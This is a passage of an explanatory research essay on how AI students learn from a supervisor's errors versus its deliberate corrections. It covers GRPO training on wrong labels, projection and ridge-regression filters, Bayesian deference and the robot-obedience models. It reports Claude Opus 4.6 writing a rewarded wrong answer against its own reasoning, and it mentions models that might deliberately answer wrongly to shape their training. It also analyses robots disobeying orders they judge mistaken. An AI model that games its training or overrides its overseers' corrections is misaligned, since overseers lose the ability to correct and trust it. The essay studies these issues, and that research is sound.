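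They then used GPT-5 Pro to find every acceptable answer to each problem, checked the labels against these answers, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with labels that were almost certainly wrong. Compared with the same model trained on clean data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these problems scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, 10 points lower on AIME, and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

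Even so, the model trained on wrong labels did slightly better than the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem. With several attempts, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Training seems to have made it more consistent but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

Zhu and Kang also found direct signs that the student was adopting the errors. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the right ones, because its answers matched the wrong labels far more often. The wrong labels were the model's own most common answers, from problems it usually got wrong, so by following its prior it also adopted the supervisor's errors. Each match earned a reward, which made the same mistake more likely next time. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

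Labels that have nothing to do with the problem did more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Unlike a random reward, a random label stays the same each time the problem comes up, so it can consistently reward a particular wrong answer. Most of these labels should have no effect, because the model would rarely produce them as answers. The damage presumably came from the few it did produce, often by guessing. Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate ten times as high as Shao and colleagues had, which may have made the collapse worse, but it can't explain the gap between clean and wrong labels, because both used the same rate.

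The errors in these experiments came from a model or a random number generator. To study human errors, Zhu and Kang used Text2SQL, the task of translating a question into a database query. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and found that 372 of them (62%) needed correcting. One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. On a test set that had also been corrected, models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones.

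This is probably the most relevant result for human oversight, because the models were much larger than those in the mathematics experiments and the mistakes were ones that people had actually made. If large models could work out what the annotators meant, cleaning the data should have made little difference. However, database questions are often ambiguous, and some of the corrections may have replaced one reasonable interpretation with another that the test set happened to share. In that case, the models trained on the original examples scored lower because they followed their supervisor. Whether the corrections fixed mistakes or only changed the interpretation, a model that disregarded its supervisor would have shown a smaller gap between training on the original data and training on the cleaned data.

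Five variants of GRPO that should cope better with errors did not solve the problem of wrong labels. When Zhu and Kang tested them with half the mathematics labels wrong, all five scored between 3.1 and 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

### How accurate does the check have to be?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out mathematically how errors in the reward should affect GRPO. They describe the check that assigns rewards by its true positive rate (TPR), the chance that it rewards a right answer, and its false positive rate (FPR), the chance that it rewards a wrong one. The direction of learning depends on the difference between them, J = TPR − FPR.

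In the simplest version of their model, an answer is either right or wrong, and p is the probability that the student gives a wrong one. During training p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive as long as the student sometimes gives right answers and sometimes wrong ones. If J is above zero, wrong answers therefore become rarer, and if it is below zero they take over.

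Suppose half the student's answers are wrong. A careless check that rewards 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3. It gives right answers an average advantage about 0.6 higher than wrong ones, so the student improves. A misleading check that rewards 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a J of −0.2. It gives right answers an average advantage 0.4 lower than wrong ones, so the student gets worse.

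| Check | TPR | FPR | J | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 70% | 40% | 0.3 | Rises |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 | Stays the same |
| Misleading | 40% | 60% | −0.2 | Falls |
| Wrong reference that half of the wrong answers match | 0% | 50% | −0.5 | Falls |

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their model also predicts that when J is positive, errors only slow learning, and the student eventually becomes as accurate as it would have with perfect rewards. If so, a check that is wrong about a third of the time would be good enough, given sufficient training.

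Random errors in the reward check cancel out over many answers, as randomly flipped labels did in Burns and colleagues' experiments, so the student would not need to know anything about its supervisor to be robust to them.

Zhu and Kang found no such safe level of error. Accuracy dropped by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and kept falling as the share of wrong labels grew. This is probably because a wrong reference answer, unlike a careless check, makes the same mistake every time the problem comes up. It rejects every right answer to that problem, so the TPR is zero and J can't be positive, as in the table's last row. A dataset with 20% wrong references may have an average J well above zero, but on a fifth of the problems, training still pushes the student the wrong way or not at all.

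Whether the model gets worse on wrongly labeled problems depends on what it learns from the correctly labeled ones. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half of the labels wrong and tracked how often its most common answer to each training problem was truly correct. At first, accuracy rose about equally on problems with right and wrong labels. Later it kept rising on problems with right labels but lagged on those with wrong labels. Student models fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's labels also did best early in training, before they had learned its errors.

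Yang and colleagues attribute the early phase to transfer, in which learning to solve correctly labelled problems also improves the student's method on mislabelled ones. Their proof assumes that the student is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label, and that the share of wrong labels stays below a threshold. The first assumption fits a strong student whose supervisor makes occasional slips, but it fails for Zhu and Kang's labels, which were the model's own most common wrong answers.

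Wrong labels can limit what a student learns even when the student never adopts them. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced correct labels with text the model was very unlikely to produce. The untrained model averaged 24.8% on six sets of mathematics problems. It reached 44.5% after training with 10% of the labels replaced, but only 36.1% with half replaced. The replacement labels didn't steer the model towards wrong answers, so the smaller gain probably came from having fewer useful problems to learn from.

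A method for repairing the damage replaces a label with the student's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and become more frequent over time. With half the labels replaced by useless text, this raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%. The method makes training more robust by favoring the student's answer over the supervisor's label, but it cannot distinguish a supervisor's mistake from a label the supervisor intended.

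### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

Most of the students in these experiments are small, but wrong rewards can also affect a much more capable model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's safety tests, describes an example from training in section 7.4. The model correctly calculated that the answer to a mathematics problem was 24, but the reference answer was wrong, and training had previously rewarded the model for answering 48. In its reasoning trace, the model repeatedly concluded that the answer was 24 and then wrote 48, which it also gave as its final answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing".

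Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and traced the 48 to a memorized answer to this problem, which the model had apparently learned separately from the calculation that led to 24. The two processes competed, and the model gave the memorized answer.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests how this could happen, assuming that Anthropic's training is broadly similar. Suppose the reward wrongly treats 48 as the correct answer to a problem whose answer is 24. The model answers 24 in 15 of 16 attempts and 48 by mistake in the other. The mistake gets an advantage of 3.87, and each correct answer gets −0.26. If the same problem comes up repeatedly, 48 becomes steadily more likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training can strengthen the link between the problem and 48 without giving the model a reason to believe that 48 is correct.

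The case doesn't fit either reading of robustness, because a student that had inferred its supervisor wanted the right answer would have answered 24, and so would one that followed its own calculation. Claude behaved more like an imitator, although its reasoning trace contained everything it needed to recognize the error. Some models reason about how training will change them, and such a model might deliberately give an answer it believes is wrong. That explanation seems less natural here, because the model kept trying to settle on 24 and the internal evidence suggested the answer it gave came from memory.

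We can't infer from one episode how often strong models adopt errors like this. The mistake may also be narrow, since a model that has memorized 48 for one problem will not necessarily get similar problems wrong, as a model that learned a wrong method would. But the episode shows that a model can find the right answer and still learn to give a wrong one when the reward is wrong.

### When robustness holds and when it fails

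Reinforcement learning seems to be robust to wrong rewards when the student almost never makes the rewarded mistake, or when the check's errors vary from one answer to the next and it still favours right answers overall. Early in training, correctly labelled problems can also make up for mislabelled ones. Robustness fails when the check keeps rewarding a mistake that the student already tends to make, or one that the student makes only occasionally but on a problem it sees many times. Being stronger helps a student mainly because it makes such mistakes less often.

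None of this depends on whether the supervisor meant to reward the answer. Take the student that rounds 2.5 to 3 with 99% confidence, and suppose that the reference answer is 2, either because of a typing error in the answer key or as a deliberate lesson in rounding half to even. In both cases, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of 16 attempts in a group will be 2. Most of the time the student therefore learns nothing and appears to ignore its supervisor. But when a single 2 appears, it gets the same large advantage of 3.87 as Claude's hypothetical slip, and repeated training could make it the student's usual answer.

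## Why would a student that filters out errors filter out corrections too?

Training on labels, like training on rewards, takes no account of what the supervisor meant. For simple models, we can calculate exactly which parts of a supervisor's labels a student learns. These calculations explain how a student can do better than the labels it trains on, and why the same process also filters out some deliberate corrections.

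### A student that can learn only some patterns

Suppose a supervisor scores a chatbot's replies and a student learns to predict the scores. The student trains on the signal g = f + e, where the target f is the score the supervisor intends for each reply and e is the supervisor's error.

Each of these is a function that assigns a number to every reply. A function's squared size is the average of its squared values over all replies, so the target's is ‖f‖², and ‖e‖² is the supervisor's mean squared error. The inner product of two functions, such as ⟨f, e⟩, is the average of their product over all replies. If it is zero, the functions are orthogonal, and the squared size of their sum equals the sum of their squared sizes, as in Pythagoras's theorem.

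The student can learn only the functions in some space S. In a common set-up, a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains one new layer on top. The frozen network turns each reply into a list of numbers, called features, and S contains every weighted sum of them. With unlimited labels, training to minimize squared error finds the function in S closest to g, which is the projection of g onto S, written Pg. The student does not learn the remainder, Qg = g − Pg, which is orthogonal to every function in S.

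Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this picture to explain why strong students outperform weak supervisors. Their main result assumes that S contains the target, so the student could in principle learn exactly what the supervisor intended. The target, the signal and the student's output then form a right-angled triangle, with the right angle at Pg, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

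‖Pg − f‖² = ‖g − f‖² − ‖g − Pg‖²

The left side is the student's error, and ‖g − f‖² is the supervisor's. The last term, the misfit, measures how far the student ends up from its own training labels. The student therefore improves on its supervisor by exactly the amount by which it fails to fit the labels. (For other convex sets of functions, it improves by at least that much.)

Measuring the misfit doesn't require correct labels, so researchers can use the result to predict improvement. The predictions closely matched the actual gains in simulations and on datasets of molecular properties. Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for weak supervisors that produce a large misfit.

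"Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes the misfit, the strong model's remaining disagreement with the weak model's labels, as erroneous knowledge that the strong model doesn't take from the weak one. But this interpretation assumes that the student can express everything the supervisor intends. Under that assumption, any part of the labels that the student can't express must be a mistake.

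Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive a formula that doesn't need this assumption. The student's output is Pf + Pe, so it misses the target by Pe − Qf. It has taken on the part of the error that lies in S and lost the part of the target that lies outside. The two parts are orthogonal, so the student's error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖², while the supervisor's is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖². Subtracting one from the other gives the student's gain over its supervisor:

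gain = ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖²

The student benefits from dropping errors it can't express, but pays for dropping any part of the target it can't express.

Equally accurate supervisors can therefore have very different effects on the same student. In one of Li and Cai's examples, each supervisor has a mean squared error of 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the target has a part of squared size 2 outside S. The student's error is 3 if the larger error lies outside S, but 6, worse than the supervisor's, if it lies inside S.

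### The same labels with two meanings

Suppose half of all replies are helpful and, independently, half cite a source. Let u be 1 for helpful replies and −1 for the rest, and let v be 1 for replies that cite a source and −1 for the rest. The two functions are orthogonal, and each has a squared size of 1. The student has a feature that tracks helpfulness but none that tracks citations, so u lies in S and v lies outside it. The supervisor's scores are g = u + v.

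If the supervisor wanted to reward only helpfulness and gave higher scores to replies with citations out of habit, then f = u, and v is an error. If the supervisor wanted the student to start valuing citations, which it had previously ignored, then f = u + v, and v is a deliberate correction. The student learns Pg = u in both cases.

| Reply | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Intended score if v is an error | Intended score if v is a correction |
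|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, cites a source | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Helpful, no source | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unhelpful, cites a source | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unhelpful, no source | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If v is an error, the supervisor misses the intended score by 1 on every reply and the student never misses, so the squared error falls from 1 to 0. If v is a correction, the supervisor is always right and the student always misses by 1, so the squared error rises from 0 to 1. The misfit is 1 in both cases, so predicting the student's improvement from the misfit gives the right answer when v is an error, but gives a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 1 when v is a correction.

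When v is an error, the student improves on its labels without any information about what the supervisor meant. It behaves as the insensitivity reading predicts, although it can't represent citations and has no opinion about them.

The replies, the supervisor's scores and the student are the same in both cases, so studying them can't show which case holds. Collecting more replies without trusted scores doesn't help either, because, as Li and Cai point out, we can add any function to the target and subtract it from the error without changing the signal. Comparing several supervisors shows where they disagree, but not whether something they all do is a mistake or intended.

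In this example, the student is perfect in one case and the supervisor is perfect in the other. Li and Cai also construct a less extreme example with two supervisors, in which a student trained on correct labels would beat both supervisors in either case. A student trained on one supervisor's labels still has a gain of 3 in one case and −1 in the other. Any method for telling from unlabeled data whether the student gained or lost will be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases, however much data it uses.

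### What trusted labels add

The missing information is a single number. If q stands for Qg, the part of the signal that the student drops, Li and Cai's formula for the gain becomes

gain = ‖q‖² − 2⟨f, q⟩

Anyone can calculate ‖q‖² from the labels and the student's output. Only ⟨f, q⟩, which measures how well the dropped part agrees with the target, depends on the supervisor's intent. In the citation example, q = v. If v is an error, ⟨f, v⟩ is 0 and the gain is 1. If v is a correction, ⟨f, v⟩ is 1 and the gain is 1 − 2 = −1.

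A few trusted labels are enough to estimate this number. Li and Cai call them anchors, and assume they match the intended answer apart from random noise. For example, the supervisor could carefully rescore a random sample of replies. A developer would then multiply each new score by 1 if the reply cites a source and by −1 if it doesn't, and take the average. With 25 replies, the average would usually be within about 0.2 of the true value, which is close enough to tell 0 from 1.

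More trusted labels are needed when the gain is small, when the labels are noisy, or when there are many separate questions to settle. In Li and Cai's simulations, getting all 256 verdicts right 90% of the time took about 100 trusted labels when the verdicts all depended on the same unknown number, and 749 when they were independent.

The sample also has to include replies that the supervisor's correction affects. If it affects only one reply in 1,000, a random sample of 100 will include no affected replies about 90% of the time.

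Trusted labels can reveal that the student is dropping a correction, but they don't fix the problem. The student in the example would still have no feature for citations, so a developer would have to add one or use the supervisor's scores directly.

### How repetition gets a signal through

Real students rarely block a pattern completely. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to the squared error, gives a softer version of the filter. Take one component of the signal, and let k be the average squared value of the feature that expresses it. With n labels and a penalty of strength a, the student learns a fraction

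nk ÷ (nk + a)

of that component. If k is large, the feature is prominent and needs only a small weight, so the penalty hardly matters. (A Bayesian learner that weighs n noisy labels against a prior arrives at the same fraction.) The table gives the fraction for a = 1.

| Component | 1 label | 10 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent (k = 10) | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
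| Faint (k = 0.1) | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Suppose the student does have a feature for citations, but a faint one with k = 0.1. One label moves the student 9% of the way towards the supervisor's citation bonus, and 100 labels move it 91% of the way. Random errors have much less effect over many labels because they partly cancel out. If every label contained a random error as large as the bonus, 100 labels would typically shift the student by only 9% of the bonus. After a single label, though, an error and a correction of the same size have the same effect.

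Ridge regression therefore separates consistent signals from inconsistent ones. This removes random slips, but a supervisor who gives answers a bonus for citations out of habit is just as consistent as one who does so on purpose. After 100 labels, the student has learned 91% of the bonus in both cases. Similarly, the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments copied errors that followed a pattern.

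A supervisor who knew the strength of the filter could compensate by exaggerating. Li and Cai give the example of a student that learns half of any signal. If the right answer is 1, the student learns 1 from a label of 2 but only 0.5 from a correct label. In practice, a supervisor would rarely know how strongly a student filters a particular correction.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to the ridge penalty. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with one layer of fixed random features, in which the student has many more features than its supervisor. By time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of each component of the supervisor's signal, where ψ is larger for components that the features express easily. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of a component with ψ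 = 1 but 5% of one with ψ = 0.01.

In the best case, the student's error is on the order of the square of its supervisor's, so a supervisor error of 0.01 (when the target has a squared size of 1) could fall to around 0.0001. If training never stops, the student ends up reproducing its supervisor. Oliveira and Paquette also found that when a target has several components, the best stopping time for one may be wrong for another. If a correction lies in a component the student learns slowly, a run short enough to keep out the supervisor's errors might end before the student has learned the correction.

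Even the number of labels can act as a filter. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analyzed a student that had the same features and training method as its supervisor and was trained without a penalty or early stopping. The student still outperformed its supervisor for some intermediate numbers of labels. With too few labels it missed too much of the signal, and with too many it inherited the supervisor's noise. They cite a large study of language models in which adding more of a supervisor's labels also eventually removed the student's advantage. If labels contain both errors and corrections, the number that best keeps out the errors may be too small to teach the corrections.

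In all these models, the student learns a pattern if it can express it and training repeats it enough, whether or not the supervisor intended it.

### The textbook full of typos

Demski, who predicted in a 2025 forum post that a sufficiently strong student would imitate its supervisor perfectly, compares the filter to reading a textbook full of typos. Most typos are ungrammatical, so a reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict them and learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. Grammar plays the role of the space S. But a reader who considered only familiar forms would also treat an unfamiliar notation that the textbook introduced deliberately as a series of typos.

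Demski expects the filter to fail once the student can model the typos, but the student may need to be much stronger than its supervisor to do that. Suppose the supervisor thinks a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. If it generates each label separately, the labels look like flips of a fair coin. A student with only the supervisor's two hypotheses can't imitate those labels, because it also needs the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Similarly, game emulators need far more computing power than the old consoles they imitate. But human students often learn to guess what a teacher wants to hear without being much more capable than the teacher.

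If Demski is right, a student that becomes stronger or sees more data will go from ignoring both errors and corrections to adopting both, without necessarily passing through a stage where it adopts only the corrections. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, however, larger students copied fewer errors, though perhaps only because they knew more answers. Demski regards how quickly the filter fails as an empirical question.

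To prevent imitation, Demski proposes making each label count for less. A standard Bayesian update treats the label as certain. A weaker update multiplies the odds of the label's answer by a factor such as 2, turning odds of 2:1 into 4:1. Enough labels would still make the student nearly certain, so Demski adds that the factors should shrink quickly enough to limit their combined effect.

This limit would make it hard to correct the student that is 99% sure 2.5 rounds to 3. Suppose the first label of 2 doubles the odds of 2, the next multiplies them by the square root of 2, the next by the fourth root, and so on. However many labels there are, together they can't multiply the odds by more than 4. The student's odds of 99:1 in favor of 3 would fall to about 25:1, leaving it 96% sure of 3. The labels could change its answer only if the limit were above 99.

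Demski wants the limit to reflect how much evidence the weak supervisor provides, so a developer could raise the limit for deliberate labels, but only if they knew which labels those were. Demski also says that the formal details are rushed and that the proposal doesn't solve every problem with weak-to-strong generalization.

### Methods that strengthen the filter

Some training methods are designed to help students disregard their supervisors' labels. Researchers have tested these methods against fixed answer keys, but we can work out roughly what each would do to a correction.

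The extra loss term that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, the auxiliary confidence loss, in effect replaces part of each label with the student's own answer. The student trains towards the mixture

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

where the student's own answer counts as a definite yes or no, however unsure the student was. The weight α rises from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training, and the maximum is 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

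Now suppose that the student must choose between 2 and 3 when it rounds 2.5. It prefers 3, and the supervisor's label is 2. When α is 0.75, the student trains towards a probability of 25% for 2 and 75% for 3. Even if it fits that target perfectly, it still answers 3, and repeating the label a thousand times doesn't change the target. (This leaves out an adjustment that keeps the numbers of yes and no answers balanced.)

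The correction is most likely to work at the start of training, while α is below one half. If the student switches its answer to 2 during that time, the confidence loss will reinforce the new answer. A student with a very confident prior may not switch in time, and the loss will then reinforce its old answer for the rest of training.

Early stopping would block any correction that the student learns too slowly. A developer needs trusted labels to find the best stopping point. If those labels include enough examples of the correction, the student's score on them will keep rising as it learns the correction, which gives the developer a reason to keep training. If the labels leave the correction out, the developer may stop training too early without noticing.

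In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) remove doubtful labels before training the student. They train a small network, the trust function, to estimate, from a supervisor model's internal activity at the end of its answer, the probability that the answer is correct. They train it on questions with known answers, then use it to select the most trustworthy labels on other questions.

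This worked well in their chess experiment. The supervisor, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, found the best move in 6.9% of puzzles. A student with 14 billion parameters solved 38.1% of test puzzles after training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels, 44.1% after training on the most trusted labels, and 39.9% after training on the same number of official solutions.

About 5% of the trusted moves differed from the official solutions. A chess engine often rated these moves higher than the official ones, and replacing them with the official moves made students perform slightly worse. In chess, a filter can therefore keep good answers that the answer key rejects, because the rules of the game determine which moves are good.

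A rounding convention has no such independent standard. The trust function learns what counts as correct from its training questions. If the answers to those questions round 2.5 to 3, the function might give a later label of 2 a low score, and the student would never see the correction. But the function might keep the label if it has mainly learned to detect how confident the supervisor model is. Including examples of the new convention among the training questions should help, but those examples would also need trusted labels.

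A strict filter also discards many labels. In one test, only 16.1% of the labels remained when the filter was strict enough to keep the error rate among them below 10%. The trust function also favored easier chess puzzles, so it might be more likely to discard corrections about difficult cases. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend that future work check whether such filtering suppresses particular demographic or ideological viewpoints. The method can't yet filter labels from people, because it relies on reading the supervisor's internal activity.

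### How far the results apply to language models

The exact results above are for models with fixed features that minimize squared error, and Li and Cai tested theirs only on simulated data. Fine-tuning all of a language model's weights can create new features, so a pattern that begins outside S may not stay there. Current language models have also been trained on text about source citations and rounding half to even, so they can presumably represent both already. The hard projection therefore poorly describes how such a model would respond to these corrections. Ridge regression is probably a better guide, because it allows the model to learn the pattern given enough consistent examples. But the number needed may be quite different for a language model, whose usual loss produces especially large updates when the model confidently predicts something other than the label.

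*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a nonlinear model in which the student has to find the right direction in a high-dimensional space. From a random starting point, the student couldn't learn the task even from correct labels. When pretraining had already brought it close to the right direction, it improved on its supervisor and then leveled off at a point determined by the supervisor's systematic bias, so consistent errors limited this student too.

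They also tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Weak-to-strong generalization failed at early checkpoints and emerged as pretraining progressed, which suggests that it depends heavily on what the student learned before it received any labels.

That could be a problem for a correction that moves the target away from where pretraining left the student. Yao and colleagues' proof covers only starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the target, depending on the form of the model. Their simulated students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away, so the real limit may be much looser.

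The students in these proofs also receive only inputs and scores, whereas a language model might read a note asking for citations, or recognize from a few worked solutions that ties are always rounded to an even number. The projection argument doesn't rule out a language model that uses such clues to tell a correction from an error.

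## When a supervisor may be mistaken, how far should a learner defer?

A language model that uses clues to tell corrections from supervisor errors still needs a way to weight each signal. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the weights if the supervisor's reliability is known.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the learner favours one at odds of 99 to 1. The supervisor, who is right 90% of the time, gives the other. The supervisor would give that answer 90% of the time if it were right and 10% of the time if it were wrong, so the learner divides its odds by 9.

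| Signals for the supervisor's answer | Odds for the learner's answer | Probability that the supervisor's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| One ordinary label | 11 to 1 | 8% |
| Two ordinary labels | 1.2 to 1 | 45% |
| Three ordinary labels | 1 to 7.4 | 88% |
| One deliberate correction, 99.9% reliable | 1 to 10 | 91% |

The same learner can therefore ignore a slip and follow a correction, as long as it can tell them apart. If one label in ten is deliberate and the learner can't tell which, it has to treat every label as about 91% reliable, which is the average. A deliberate correction then only reduces the odds in favor of the learner's own answer to 9.8 to 1, so the learner keeps that answer.

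The table also assumes that the supervisor's errors are independent. If the supervisor would repeat the same mistake every time, the second and third labels add no information and the odds stay at 11 to 1. The number of labels needed also depends on how accurate the learner thinks the supervisor is. A learner that thinks the supervisor is right only 60% of the time needs 12 independent labels to change its answer, and one that thinks the supervisor is guessing will never change it.

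### Inferring how reliable a supervisor is

A learner could estimate how reliable a supervisor is from the supervisor's record, but only if it knows which past signals were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour fits any set of wants, given a suitable account of the person's biases. Their theorem assumes that the learner can already predict everything the person does, so further observation can't help it identify the mistakes.

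Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd explanations that fit any person's behaviour perfectly. The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, wants only to perform exactly the actions they do perform, or wants to avoid those actions and fails every time. Each takes hardly more words to state than the behaviour itself, so favouring simple explanations doesn't count against them. Without further assumptions, some set of wants fits the evidence and makes the learner's shortfall at least half the worst possible, whatever the learner does.

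They also argue that a realistic account of a person must be more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This part, which they present as a conjecture, is weaker. Human behaviour is itself complicated, and if wants and biases produce it, its shortest description might mention them. But even then, the same account with the wants reversed would be about as simple.

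Ordinary assumptions about people can rule out the reversed account. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They added either that the person is fairly good at getting what they want, or that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. (The known tasks serve the same purpose as the trusted labels in Li and Cai's analysis.)

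They tested this on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network that learned them planned so imprecisely that an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did even better. A current language model has far more information about human biases than that network had, so the result is weak evidence about what such a model could infer.

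A learner with the wrong model of a person can badly misjudge what that person wants. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that attributes all lapses to a taste for immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the usual mathematical models of how preferences lead to behaviour and finds that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred preferences.

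A supervisor's written explanations are also behaviour, so the theorem covers them too. A note such as "ties go to the even number" helps only a learner that assumes people usually mean what they write. Whether language models apply this assumption to their own training data is a separate question.

### Reading actions as messages

How far a supervisor can correct a learner may depend on whether the learner treats the supervisor's actions as messages. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a robot that helps a person build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a third, and then the robot adds the fourth. The person wants either a tall shape, with one new block on top and one at the side, or a short shape, with both new blocks at the side.

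Suppose the robot assumes that the person is just doing the task. Someone who wants the short shape must place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so they will start at the side half the time. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of the short shape. If the robot initially gave the short shape a 20% probability, it now gives it 33%. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot adds a block on top and completes it. If the person had placed a block on top instead, that would have ruled out the short shape. Whenever the robot is initially more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, the person has no way to get the short one.

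Now suppose the robot assumes that the person knows it is watching and wants to be understood. Someone who wanted the tall shape would then have put their block on top, because that can't be misread, so a block at the side must mean the short shape. If the person does reason this way and makes no mistakes, the robot becomes certain of the short shape, whatever it believed at first.

The drawback is that people often act without meaning to send a message. Someone who wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side will get the short one. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that when the person and robot share a goal in a game, the literal interpretation is safer if the robot might be wrong about whether the person is teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that looks for messages responds more to what people do, which gives them more control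 over the result. Both points seem right. A student that treated every label as a message would have a higher correction uptake rate, but also a higher error adoption rate.

### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what a robot gains and loses by disobeying. In its model, a person and a robot want the same thing, but only the person knows what it is. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Each action has several features, such as speed or cost, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it estimates them from the orders.

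Two quantities describe the robot. Its obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the average extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order:

autonomy advantage = average of (reward for the robot's action − reward for the ordered action)

When the robot obeys, the two rewards are equal, so any advantage must come from orders it disobeyed. Suppose a person gives the best order 80% of the time, and following a bad order lowers the reward by one point. A robot that has learned exactly what the person wants will follow the good orders and replace the bad ones, so its obedience is 80% and its autonomy advantage is 0.2 points per order.

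Weak-to-strong generalization works in the same way, since a student can only outperform its supervisor by departing from some of the supervisor's answers.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person never errs, each order is the best action under every set of weights that the robot still considers possible, so the robot has no reason to do anything else. If the person sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns enough to recognize bad orders, and from then on it follows an order only when it is the best action. A robot can eventually gain more by disobeying the bad orders of a less rational person, but it takes longer to learn from that person because their orders are less informative.

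These proofs assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with incorrect models. When the model left out some of the features the person cared about, the robots obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had followed every order. When the model included irrelevant features, the robots obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a fully obedient robot.

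To see why a missing feature leads to disobedience, suppose a robot considers only speed and gives it a single weight. A positive weight makes the fastest option best, and a negative weight makes the slowest best. No weight makes a middling speed best, so the robot can only interpret an order to go 30 miles an hour as a mistake, though the person may have been thinking of noise, which the robot's model leaves out. In the same way, the student with no feature for citations treated the supervisor's citation bonus as something to drop.

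*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) suggests that an agent able to modify itself could lose such features later. If it discarded concepts that didn't help it earn reward, perhaps including consent or deception, corrections involving those concepts would "register as noise". The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't claim to have shown this in deployed systems.

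A robot's refusal of an early order can reveal a fault in its model. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot using maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the orders most probable, will follow its first order if any weights could make that order best. This holds as long as the robot's cap on the size of the weights is large enough. With a good model, some weights should make almost any first order best.

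The robot can therefore obey its first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it would have refused more than a few, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen the others' results in the long run.

A robot may also misjudge how often people err. The robot that performs best when its model is correct weighs orders against its prior, so this mistake changes what it does, as it did for the learner that needed 12 labels. The maximum-likelihood robot has no prior, and it chooses the same actions whatever level of human error it assumes. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that judge when to obey, but that for now robots should "err on the side of obedience".

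### The off-switch game

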